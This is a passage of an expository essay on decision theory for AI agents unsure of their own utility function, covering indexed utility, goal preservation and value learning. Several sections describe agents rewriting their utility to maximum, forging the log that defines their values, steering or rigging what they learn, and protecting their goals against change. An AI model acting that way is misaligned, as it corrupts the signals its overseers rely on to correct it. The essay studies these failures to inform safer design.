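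Such trades make related prices consistent, but they don't reveal which statement is true. A trader can't profit this way from prices of 60 and 40 cents for two opposite verdicts, or from prices of 10 and 90. The agent might do better by finishing some shorter reflections, lasting a day or a week, and looking for a pattern in their verdicts. The prices would come to reflect such a pattern, but the agent would never be able to test whether it continued through centuries of further reflection. Its probabilities about its values could therefore be consistent and still badly wrong.

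### Choosing with an indexed utility function

Logical induction also leaves open how the agent should choose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) addresses this for agents that face a sequence of decisions, including bets on digits of pi and games against other agents. In this theory, each hypothesis consists of recommended options and promised rewards. A rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the promised rewards. Because the theory relies on repeated decisions and observable rewards, it helps less when an agent must choose a single project once and cannot yet evaluate the result.

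That agent can use ordinary expected utility if it treats the output of C as part of what it is uncertain about. Let $c$ be the output of C, and let $U(o, c)$ be the utility of outcome $o$ if C outputs $c$. This is an indexed utility, because it depends both on the outcome and on the fact that settles which candidate is the agent's own. $U(o, 0)$ is the same as $U_A(o)$, and $U(o, 1)$ is the same as $U_B(o)$. If $o_{a,c}$ is the outcome of act $a$ when C outputs $c$, then

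$$EU(a) = \sum_c P(c)\,U(o_{a,c}, c).$$

For the three plans open to the agent, this gives:

- Project A now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Project B now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4
- Wait for C to finish, then do the project it favours: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

The agent should wait, and learning its own values is worth 9 − 6 = 3. In a frozen mixture, $U_A$ would keep its weight of 0.6 even after C had output 1. With indexed utility, $U_A$ counts only if it is the agent's own function.

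If the agent couldn't wait, doing what the likelier candidate recommends could be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that counts against this rule. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without curing it. Two others are a perfect cure and a fatal drug, but Jill can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the safe drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. Jill should prescribe the safe drug, although she knows it isn't the best one. Similarly, if the agent with program C had a compromise project worth 8 under both candidates, it should prefer that to starting project A today, even though each candidate ranks some other project higher.

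### When learning is worth the delay

The advantage of learning before choosing is quite general. The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well. Let $s$ be a result the agent might learn, and let $a^*$ be the act it would choose without learning it. If it learns $s$ first and then chooses the best act, its expected utility is the left-hand side of

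$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \sum_c P(c \mid s)\,U(o_{a,c}, c) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s) \sum_c P(c \mid s)\,U(o_{a^*,c}, c) = \sum_c P(c)\,U(o_{a^*,c}, c).$$

The inequality holds because $a^*$ is still available whatever the agent learns, so the best act can't be worse than $a^*$. The final step holds because the agent's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it is to end up with each, average to its present ones. The right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing $a^*$ now.

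Suppose the agent could run a quick test today that predicts C's output correctly 80 percent of the time, whichever output it is. Following the test would give the agent a 0.8 probability of doing the right project, raising its expected utility from 6 to 8. A test that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, since following it yields 6, which the agent can get by doing project A without any test. The full run of C would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 if it took no time, but the delay reduces this to 3. More generally, the agent should wait for C unless it is already more than 90 percent sure of the output.

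In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot applied the same reasoning to tastes in their economic model of adaptive utility, in which a consumer does not know her own utility function. She starts with probabilities for what it might be, tries things, sees how much she likes them, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. It can then make sense for her to choose something other than what she expects to enjoy most. Suppose a diner has ten evenings in a town. Her usual dish is worth 6 to her, and an unfamiliar one is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The unfamiliar dish has an expected utility of only 5.2. But if she tries it on the first evening and then sticks with whichever dish is better, her expected total is 5.2 + 9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6) = 73.6, against 60 if she never tries it.

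The arithmetic is the same as for the agent with program C. Both calculations assume that learning reveals the agent's tastes without changing them.

Good's result also assumes that the agent will go on to maximize expected utility. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows what can happen when an agent isn't sure it should maximize expected utility. Rita can keep a sticker, worth 32 to her, or stake it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96. Under ordinary expected utility, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. Under a rival theory that gives more weight to bad outcomes, it is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24, so she should keep the sticker. Rita gives each theory a probability of one half, and an oracle offers to tell her for free which one is correct.

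Surprisingly, on both theories Rita does better to gamble straight away than to ask the oracle. If she asks, she will gamble or keep the sticker depending on the answer. Ordinary expected utility values this plan at 40, compared with 48 for gambling straight away, and the rival theory values it at 22, compared with 24. Russell traces the problem to using each theory to evaluate cases in which it is false, and considers a rule that counts each theory's valuation only where that theory is correct. Under this rule, gambling is worth 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 24 = 36 and asking is worth 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40, so Rita should ask.

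Indexed utility follows the same principle. Russell also argues that always wanting to know the correct theory is, in general, inconsistent with always wanting to know the empirical facts. The agent with program C avoids this conflict because both of its candidates call for ordinary expected utility. Russell's rule then gives the expected value of $U(o, c)$, and Good's argument applies to both observations and computations. This isn't guaranteed for an agent that is also unsure how to treat risk.

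### The problem of scale

All these calculations assume that a 10 under $U_A$ is as good as a 10 under $U_B$. Suppose we multiply every value of $U_B$ by 3. As with the walker's utilities, this changes none of the choices that the function supports by itself, so if C outputs 1, the new version describes the agent's values equally well. But project B is now worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 today, while project A is still worth 6. If the agent has to act today, it should do B instead of A, although neither its values nor its evidence has changed.

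Adding a constant to $U_B$ would not change the order of the plans, as long as the agent can't affect which candidate is its own. If every outcome under $U_B$ were worth 100 more, all three plans would gain 0.4 × 100 = 40. The difficulty is therefore the unit of measurement. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, which is about moral theories, compares adding up utilities without a common unit to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

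Philosophers have studied the problem mainly in connection with moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is morally right or good. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) describes a lottery winner deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to her family. She gives probability 0.4 to an impartial theory that rates the charity at 1,000 and her family at 10, and probability 0.6 to a theory that rates them at 40 and 60. Giving to the charity has the higher expected value, 424 to 40. Multiplying the second theory's numbers by 50 would represent that theory equally well, but giving to her family would then have the higher expected value, 1,804 to 1,600.

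Makins also discusses swamping, in which a theory the agent considers very unlikely still dominates her decision because its numbers are large. With the original figures, the lottery winner should choose the charity even if she thought the impartial theory only 2 percent likely. Without a common unit, she can't tell whether that is a reasonable response to high stakes or results entirely from the scale chosen for the numbers.

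The problem is less serious for the choice between acting and waiting. Let $k$ be the number by which somebody multiplies $U_B$. Then:

- Project A now is worth 6.
- Project B now is worth $4k$.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × $9k$ = 5.4 + $3.6k$.

If the agent must choose between the two projects today, the better one changes at $k = 1.5$. But waiting is better than both for every $k$ between 1/6 and 13.5. If waiting lost nothing, it would be worth $6 + 4k$, which is more than either project at any scale. An agent can therefore know that it should find out what it values even when it doesn't yet know how to compare the candidate utility functions. How it compares them matters most when it would lose too much by waiting to find out.

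### Ways to fix an exchange rate

One response is to normalize the candidates so that they all have the same range. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed doing this separately for every decision, by giving the best available option the same value under every candidate and doing the same for the worst. In the example, this undoes the multiplication by 3 and makes A the better project today. But it also lets options the agent would never choose affect the result. Suppose the agent could also wreck both projects, which would be worth −10 under $U_A$ and 0 under the original $U_B$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $U_A$ then gives 1 to project A, 0.5 to project B and 0 to wrecking both, while $U_B$ gives 1 to project B and 0 to the other two. Project A is worth 0.6 and project B is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent would switch from A to B. Lockhart's method also treats each decision as equally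 important under every candidate, even if the choice would hardly matter to the agent under one of them.

Another approach is to find something the candidates agree on. Jacob Ross suggested taking two outcomes they don't disagree about and using the difference in value between them as a common unit. This works if there is only one such pair. But suppose both candidates value saving a painting and saving a forest, and the forest is worth twice as much as the painting under one and six times as much under the other. If the agent scales the functions so that the painting has the same value under both, the second function comes out three times larger than if it equalizes the forest instead. A factor of 3 is enough to reverse the choice between the projects. Other candidates have no values in common. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a theory on which only happiness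 matters and another on which only virtue does.

The agent could also stipulate an exchange rate, which may be entirely legitimate for an artificial agent. If whoever defined its values wrote a single function $U(o, c)$, with all its numbers on one scale, the rate is part of the definition and needs no further justification. If the definition only provides two separate functions, the agent has to choose the rate, and whether it chooses one above or below 1.5 determines which project it does today. Its past behaviour wouldn't reveal a correct rate. An agent that values doing project B today twice as much as project A might have tripled $U_B$ and given it a probability of 0.4, or left $U_B$ alone and given it a probability of two thirds. William MacAskill has argued that moral theories don't need stipulation, because choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option, is a real quantity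 like electric charge. But physicists can measure charge, and it is unclear how anyone would measure the choiceworthiness that two rival theories assign.

Jennifer Carr's approach avoids comparing theories. On her view, as *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* presents it, the agent considers "the genuine degree of moral choiceworthiness" of each option, whatever that is, and maximizes its expected value:

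$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] = \sum_{\lambda} P\big(u(a) = \lambda\big)\,\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ runs over the possible degrees of choiceworthiness of act $a$. Each act has only one unknown number, and the agent doesn't need to know which theory it comes from. This suits an agent that doesn't know its own utility function, because it already thinks of that function under a single description, "whatever C yields". Logical induction also treats an uncomputed number this way when assigning it an expected value.

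But the description doesn't always determine a number. If C outputs 1, the original $U_B$ and the tripled one are equally good accounts of the agent's values, so the code doesn't determine whether the unknown utility of project B is 10 or 30. Carr defines the possible degrees of choiceworthiness relative to one another, which assumes they have a common measure. Her approach seems best for an agent whose definition supplies that measure, and such an agent has no problem of scale.

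None of these responses produces a common unit from two unrelated functions, and there may not be one. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* proposes representing such cases with imprecise choiceworthiness. Chile's latitude, for example, is most accurately given as a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, rather than as a single uncertain number. The agent could likewise treat $k$ as a range of admissible scales. If that range runs from 1/2 to 3, the agent has no determinate answer about which project to do today, but waiting is better than either on every admissible scale.

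### How far moral uncertainty is a fair model

The comparison with moral uncertainty is fair as far as the arithmetic goes. In both cases an agent assigns probabilities to several ways of valuing its options and has to combine them without an obvious common unit. It may also be reasonable in both to act on an unlikely possibility if enough depends on it. Makins compares a person who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable, but avoids it because it might be seriously wrong, to someone wearing a seatbelt.

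Some difficulties with moral uncertainty don't carry over to uncertainty about one's own utility function. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments neither assign numbers to actions nor rank them, so a person who thinks the Commandments may be correct can't include them in an average. Each of Program C's two possible outputs yields a complete utility function, though a person's candidate values may be much less tidy. Some philosophers also hold that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, however uncertain they are. That may be a defensible view of moral obligation, but an agent that hasn't worked out its own utility function can't use the advice to do what that function ranks highest.

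The largest difference is that a morally uncertain person has desires of her own, apart from the candidate theories. Makins argues that standard methods go wrong by leaving these desires out. He proposes that she ask how much she would desire each option supposing that a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The lottery winner could then compare a malaria charity in a world of impartial duties with her family's security in a world of special obligations, because both desires are hers. This is a plausible way for a person to find a common scale, but the agent with program C can't use it. $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the only values it might have, so it has no separate desires for weighing one against the other.

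## Judging a plan by present or by later values

A drone is carrying a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. It gives equal weight to two utility functions, one for delivering to the customer's home and one for delivering to the office. It can find out where the customer is, at a small loss of value. Suppose a sandwich in the right place is worth 10. If the drone flies to the house without checking, the delivery has a weighted value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it checks, it will fly to either the house or the office, and each delivery still has a value of 5 under the same weights. Checking therefore seems slightly worse than guessing, so the drone guesses and flies to the wrong place half the time.

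The drone makes a mistake when it uses its weights from before checking to judge what it will do afterwards. Once it has checked, only one of the two functions applies, and it will deliver the sandwich to the place that scores higher under that function. Checking is therefore worth 10, minus the small penalty for checking.

The agent with program C can make the same mistake. Suppose it judges tomorrow's projects with the frozen mixture $0.6\,U_A + 0.4\,U_B$. If C outputs 0, its future self will do project A, which the mixture values at 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. If C outputs 1, its future self will do project B, which the mixture values at 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Waiting is then worth

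$$0.6 \times 5.4 + 0.4 \times 3.6 = 4.68.$$

An agent using the mixture starts project A at once because it is worth 6 today, whereas waiting is worth 9 under indexed utility. Both calculations use the same probabilities for the same events, but they differ in the value they give to the future self carrying out project B after C has output 1. This is worth 9 under indexed utility and 3.6 under the mixture, which keeps its old weights.

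Even if the delay lost no value, the agent would not wait, since waiting would be worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, still less than 6. An agent with a frozen mixture already knows which act the mixture ranks highest, so learning more about C can only lead its future self to choose a different act. If it missed today's chance, it would even give up as much as 5.4 − 4.68 = 0.72 in value to commit its future self to project A regardless of C's output.

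Armstrong calls this error the naive "cake or death" problem, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. His agent is equally unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present weights. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, which are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by the same weights, an average of 1. So it doesn't ask. If the agent instead judged each act by the values it would have after hearing the answer, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without realising it. They need only replace one probability in the formula, that a utility function is correct in the world where the outcome occurs, with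 the probability that it is correct given the agent's present evidence.

### The argument that agents preserve their goals

The agent with the frozen mixture follows an argument many people find convincing. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions, because an agent evaluates any change with its current function, and a future self with a different function would usually do worse by that standard. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now cares about.

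Omohundro also expects such systems to clarify their goals. Designers may leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. If the system can foresee that later versions will modify themselves, it has a reason to work out its goals first, so that those versions can serve them. For an agent that doesn't know its own utility function, this seems better advice than preserving whatever mixture it starts with. But the agent can follow it only if it sees the mixture as a provisional estimate, because an agent that treats the mixture as its goal has nothing left to clarify.

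Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, put the argument for goal preservation in mathematical form in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). He concludes that, given some common assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues object that Hibbard established only that one of the best available plans involves no modification. The agent might rate other plans equally good even though they include a harmful modification. Everitt and colleagues set out to find when every optimal plan is safe.

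### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In their model, the agent does two things at each step $t$. It takes an ordinary action, such as moving a chess piece, and it picks the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less. Let $Q$ be the value the agent gives to its present choice, $V$ the value it gives to everything afterwards, and $h$ the history up to and including this step. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

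- A hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it will have by then: $Q = \mathbb{E}[u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V(h)]$.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy $\pi$ however it modifies itself: $Q = \mathbb{E}[u_t(h) + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h)]$.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts its behaviour from the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that the modification would give it: $Q = \mathbb{E}[u_t(h) + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)]$.

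Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent will type it, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no plan can score higher. More generally, the first theorem states that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to replace its utility function with one that rates everything as perfect.

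An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it predicts that it will keep playing good chess either way, so it may wreck its own motivation by accident. By the second theorem, self-modification never affects the value an ignorant agent gives to a plan.

The realistic agent foresees that with a utility of 1 guaranteed, its future self would have no reason to play well. That future self would win fewer games, which is bad by the agent's current utility function, so the agent does not use the command. According to the third theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original function $u_1$, at least in the situations it reaches. To prove this by contradiction, suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act badly after some observation it considers possible. Taking the same outward action and keeping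 the old policy would have had a higher expected value, so adopting the new one was not optimal.

This theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its beliefs about what it will observe do not depend on which modifications it makes. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent starts with a policy that is optimal for $u_1$. The agent with program C cannot meet this condition, because it cannot tell which project is optimal without C's output. Like Dewey's formula, the model also does not represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

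One way to fit this agent into the model is to let $u_1$ be the frozen mixture. The theorem then applies, with the unwelcome result that the agent will protect the mixture. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

Alternatively, we can treat C's output as an observation that arrives tomorrow and let $u_1$ be the indexed function $U(o, c)$. The agent then has one function throughout. When C outputs 1, the agent fills in the second argument, so it has no earlier function to defend. This also removes an apparent conflict in the literature. Armstrong says the agent should judge future acts by the values it will have later, while Everitt and colleagues say it should judge them by the function it has now. The agent can do both if its present function is $U(o, c)$ and its later values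 are that same function with $c$ known. An agent that went by its later values without such a fixed function would be hedonistic, and could satisfy itself by typing the command.

### When changing one's function pays

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that values the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. The function might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part is worthwhile. Or the agent might deter an attack by visibly acquiring a taste for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off.

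Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the third exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that adopting a new function can serve the old one better than keeping the old one and just behaving as the new one would direct, because other agents may respond to the function itself. A change is therefore likely to serve the old function only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what it values.

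In one case, a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has, the machine gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can predict this, so she treats it badly. If the machine could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, both would be better off. In another case, two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80 dollars can probably get 80, unless the other agent has the same preference.

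In these cases, the agent's observations depend on how it modifies itself, so the cases don't contradict the third theorem. But they show that an agent can lose control of its self-modification. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks, and to build trust, both adopt a function that gives the two goods equal weight. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new function, enough extra thumbtacks can make up for a universe without paperclips, so they agree. Each change was an improvement by the function they had at the time, but the first machine now works against its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have added a clause at the start that forbade later changes its original function would count as a loss.

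None of this gives an agent a reason to change its utility function merely because it has learned something. Miller and colleagues mention an agent, equivalent to the one with program C, that wants one thing if an unproved mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. It would learn from a proof which to pursue, but its utility function would stay the same. At most, it might save memory by deleting the half of the function it no longer needs.

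### Rigging the verdict

Treating C's output as an observation leaves a gap, which Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote. They prove that a realistic agent won't tamper with its utility function, but their theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the observations the agent feeds into that function.

Suppose that project B, if done tomorrow, would be worth 15 under $U_B$ instead of 9. Overnight the computer will write C's output in a log, and tomorrow's self will read the log and do the matching project. If the agent waits honestly, its expected utility is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 15 = 11.4. But it could also sneak in tonight and write "1" in the log itself, so that tomorrow's self does project B for certain. Whether this pays depends on what the second argument of $U(o, c)$ refers to:

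| | Wait honestly | Forge a "1" |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ is whatever the log says | 11.4 | 15 |
| $c$ is what C really outputs | 11.4 | 6 |

If the log determines the agent's values, forging a "1" makes $U_B$ its utility function, and project B is worth 15. If C determines them, the forgery only deceives tomorrow's self, so project B is worth 15 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, which gives an expected value of 6.

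This difference did not show up in the original example because both projects were worth 9 tomorrow, so an agent that goes by the log would have scored 9 with or without forging. The temptation to forge arises when one candidate is easier to satisfy than the other. Since the unit of $U_B$ is partly a matter of convention, whether an agent that goes by the log will cheat may depend on the scale somebody chose. The other agent loses 5.4 by forging whatever the scale, because if project B is worth $b$ tomorrow, honest waiting is worth 5.4 + 0.4$b$ and forging is worth 0.4$b$.

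Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the same choice. It has an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but if its goal is to win games, a false count is useless to it. Hibbard proposes generalizing this remedy by defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen. He judges this from his beliefs about them, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make those beliefs false. His case rests on two worked examples, not a general proof, and he concedes that an agent's designers must describe what it should care about before it has built its model. The approach fails if nothing in the model matches their description.

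### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent's attempts to steer what it learns about its values. The agent could do this without forging anything, by putting its question to the person most likely to give a convenient answer, asking when that person is tired, or wording the question ambiguously.

Judging acts by later values does not prevent this, as his "sophisticated" version of cake or death shows. The agent has now worked out that the answer will be "cake" if it asks, but it remains evenly divided until it does. If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it fully, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and value them at half weight, for 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask, and might have given up something to hear the answer.

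The trouble is that the agent can predict which way its values will move and hasn't moved them already. Bayesian reasoners can't do this with ordinary beliefs, since their possible later probabilities average to their present ones, as in Good's argument about free information. Armstrong asks for the same rule to apply to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate $u$ and every action $a$,

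$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{later}}(u) \mid a\big] = P_{\text{now}}(u),$$

where $P(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the correct function. An honest reading of the log satisfies this, because the probability of $U_B$ will go to 1 with probability 0.4 and to 0 otherwise. When the log itself defines the agent's values, forging breaks the rule by moving the expected probability from 0.4 to 1.

Even this rule is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option. It expects to make three of whichever is easy, at half weight, for a utility of 1.5. A reliable source offers to reveal that the right option is the hard one. The agent would then make one of that option at full weight, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not listen. The message doesn't make either cake or death more likely to be right,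 and the average probabilities stay at one half. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it holds conditional on any fact, including "cakes are hard to make". He isn't sure how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, or whether the rule is too strict.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general theory of the problem. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. A banker's career brings a reward of 10 and a doctor's brings 1, each by its own standard. The result depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

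If the child knows that the parents agree but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. The child is discovering a fact that was there all along. In general, a learning process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule connects each possible environment $\mu$ to the correct reward function $R$, and the agent learns about $R$ only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

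If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask. A process is unriggable if no policy can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child expects even odds whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the result. But no underlying fact about the right career can make both parents' answers correct if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say. It could therefore be in the world where the parents disagree, so banking must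 be the right career in that world. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, medicine must be the right career there too.

An agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its side. Normally it will want its own side to win, but before the toss it can make itself want the opponent to win instead. Either way, the odds that it ends up wanting white to win are even, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

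With a riggable process, an agent may accept a result that is worse by every standard it could end up with. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child will still ask her and get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, because asking the father would lead to medicine and a reward of 1. But if banking is right, asking the father would have yielded 10 rather than 9, and if medicine is right, 1 rather than 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the agent's best policy gives up reward with certainty under all of them. This never happens with an unriggable process.

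They also ran a small simulation. A simple learning program controls an agent on a grid with money on one square, a stethoscope on another and a parent at either side. Each move costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts whatever the first parent it visits says, and gives each career half weight until then. A second agent treats the correct career as the one the mother would name if it went straight to her, and the experimenters count this as the truth. The results were:

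| What the agents know beforehand | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the correct score | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent goes to the mother and is told something it already knows. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither, keeps half its weight on banking, and takes the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. The simulated world is tiny and its figures follow from the set-up by simple arithmetic, so the simulation illustrates this behaviour but isn't evidence of how often real systems would show it. It does show how high an agent can score by its own measure while failing at the task.

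An agent that must maximize the reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximize the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would have written. This second goal is an example of a remedy that works for any learning process, though Armstrong and colleagues admit that the remedy requires a lot of precise work in advance. If people can correct the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable.

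The output of program C resembles the second kind of envelope, since the agent's actions can't affect it. But the formal definition of uninfluenceable learning refers to a set of possible environments. To apply the definition to C, the agent has to include one environment in which C outputs 0 and another in which it outputs 1, although one of them is logically impossible.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

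Armstrong's other remedy doesn't require a fact behind the agent's values. *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces it with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that money does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity on her behalf, she can switch her own £10 to Oxfam and lose nothing by her own standards. In the same way, one could in principle compensate an agent for a change in its values. A designer can do this without money, by adding constants to the agent's utility. When the agent switches from function $u$ to function $v$, its overall utility changes from $u$ to

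$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u).$$

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under $v$ once it has switched. The third adds what it would have expected under $u$ if the switch had failed. The signal for the switch passes through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the agent can reason about this failure.

Suppose an agent follows $U_A$ and expects to achieve 9, and a signal would switch it to $U_B$, under which it would expect 15. After the switch its score is $U_B$ − 15 + 9. It therefore expects 9 either way and has no reason to forge or block the signal. The constants don't affect its choices, so after the switch it pursues $U_B$. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on $U_A$ before the change and purely on $U_B$ afterwards.

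The drawback is that an indifferent agent also has no reason to want the truth. Before the switch, an indifferent agent whose present function is the frozen mixture acts as if that mixture were going to last forever. In the original table, it values project A at 6 today and 5.4 tomorrow, so it starts project A at once and gives up a plan worth 9. Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He also reports worries, from a paper he co-wrote, that the agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values and might build helpers that lack it. A designer could add a separate desire to learn, but this would upset the balance that keeps the agent indifferent, and it would again have some reason to influence what it learns.

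Indifference therefore suits a machine whose overseers want to correct it but can't yet define what would make a correction right. An agent that already has a definition, such as program C, loses the main benefit of that definition if it is indifferent.

### When the evidence can be corrupted

A comment on *Proper value learning through indifference* argues that if there is a true utility function to discover, a rational agent wouldn't tamper with the evidence, because that would destroy information it needs. The reply is that this holds only if the agent can't affect whatever defines the true function. For a machine in early development, it is much easier to define the function by pointing to an input field that its programmers control, and the machine may be able to reach that field.

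The agent with program C is safe in this respect if its values depend on C as a mathematical object, because no action can change what a given program outputs. But if its values are carelessly defined to depend on "the output of the program stored on this disk", it can replace that program with one that outputs 1. Under that definition, $U_B$ is then its real utility function, so this time the agent hasn't deceived its future self.

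Even with a careful definition, an agent that scores its plans by how good they will look tomorrow will forge the log, because tomorrow's self, taken in by the forgery, will be certain that C outputs 1 and will value project B at 15. The agent should use the later values, meaning $U_B$ if C outputs 1, but weight them by its present probability of 0.4 that C does so. The two methods agree when the agent learns honestly, because its possible later probabilities then average to its present ones, but they differ when it can corrupt its own evidence.

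An agent that calculates this way will want to protect the log from everyone else. Suppose project B is still worth 15 tomorrow, but accidents and saboteurs leave the log correct only 80 percent of the time, whatever C outputs. Following the log is worth 0.8 × 11.4 = 9.12, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 2.28 in expected value to make it fully reliable. If the log were right less than about 53 percent of the time, the agent would do better to ignore it and start project A today.

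So tying values to a logical fact removes the motive to rig the verdict for an easier life, but not every motive to interfere. Suppose today's chance has passed, and the agent has studied C's code and become 95 percent sure that it outputs 0. It expects the overnight run to give the right answer only 80 percent of the time, and it knows that tomorrow's self will follow the log without question. Leaving the log alone is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 15 = 7.44. Writing "0" in it tonight is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Although the agent cares only about what C actually outputs, it still has a reason to forge the log, because it trusts its own judgement more than the evidence its future self will follow.

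## Binding a future self or leaving it free

An agent that distrusts its future self can openly take options away from it, as the contract for project A would, rather than deceive it. In the classic example, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him when he begs them to let him go.

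### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose Ulysses values hearing the song and getting home at 10, getting home with wax in his own ears at 6, and steering for the Sirens at 0. He knows that he will want to steer for them while the song lasts, so the outcome he gets depends on how he plans for that.

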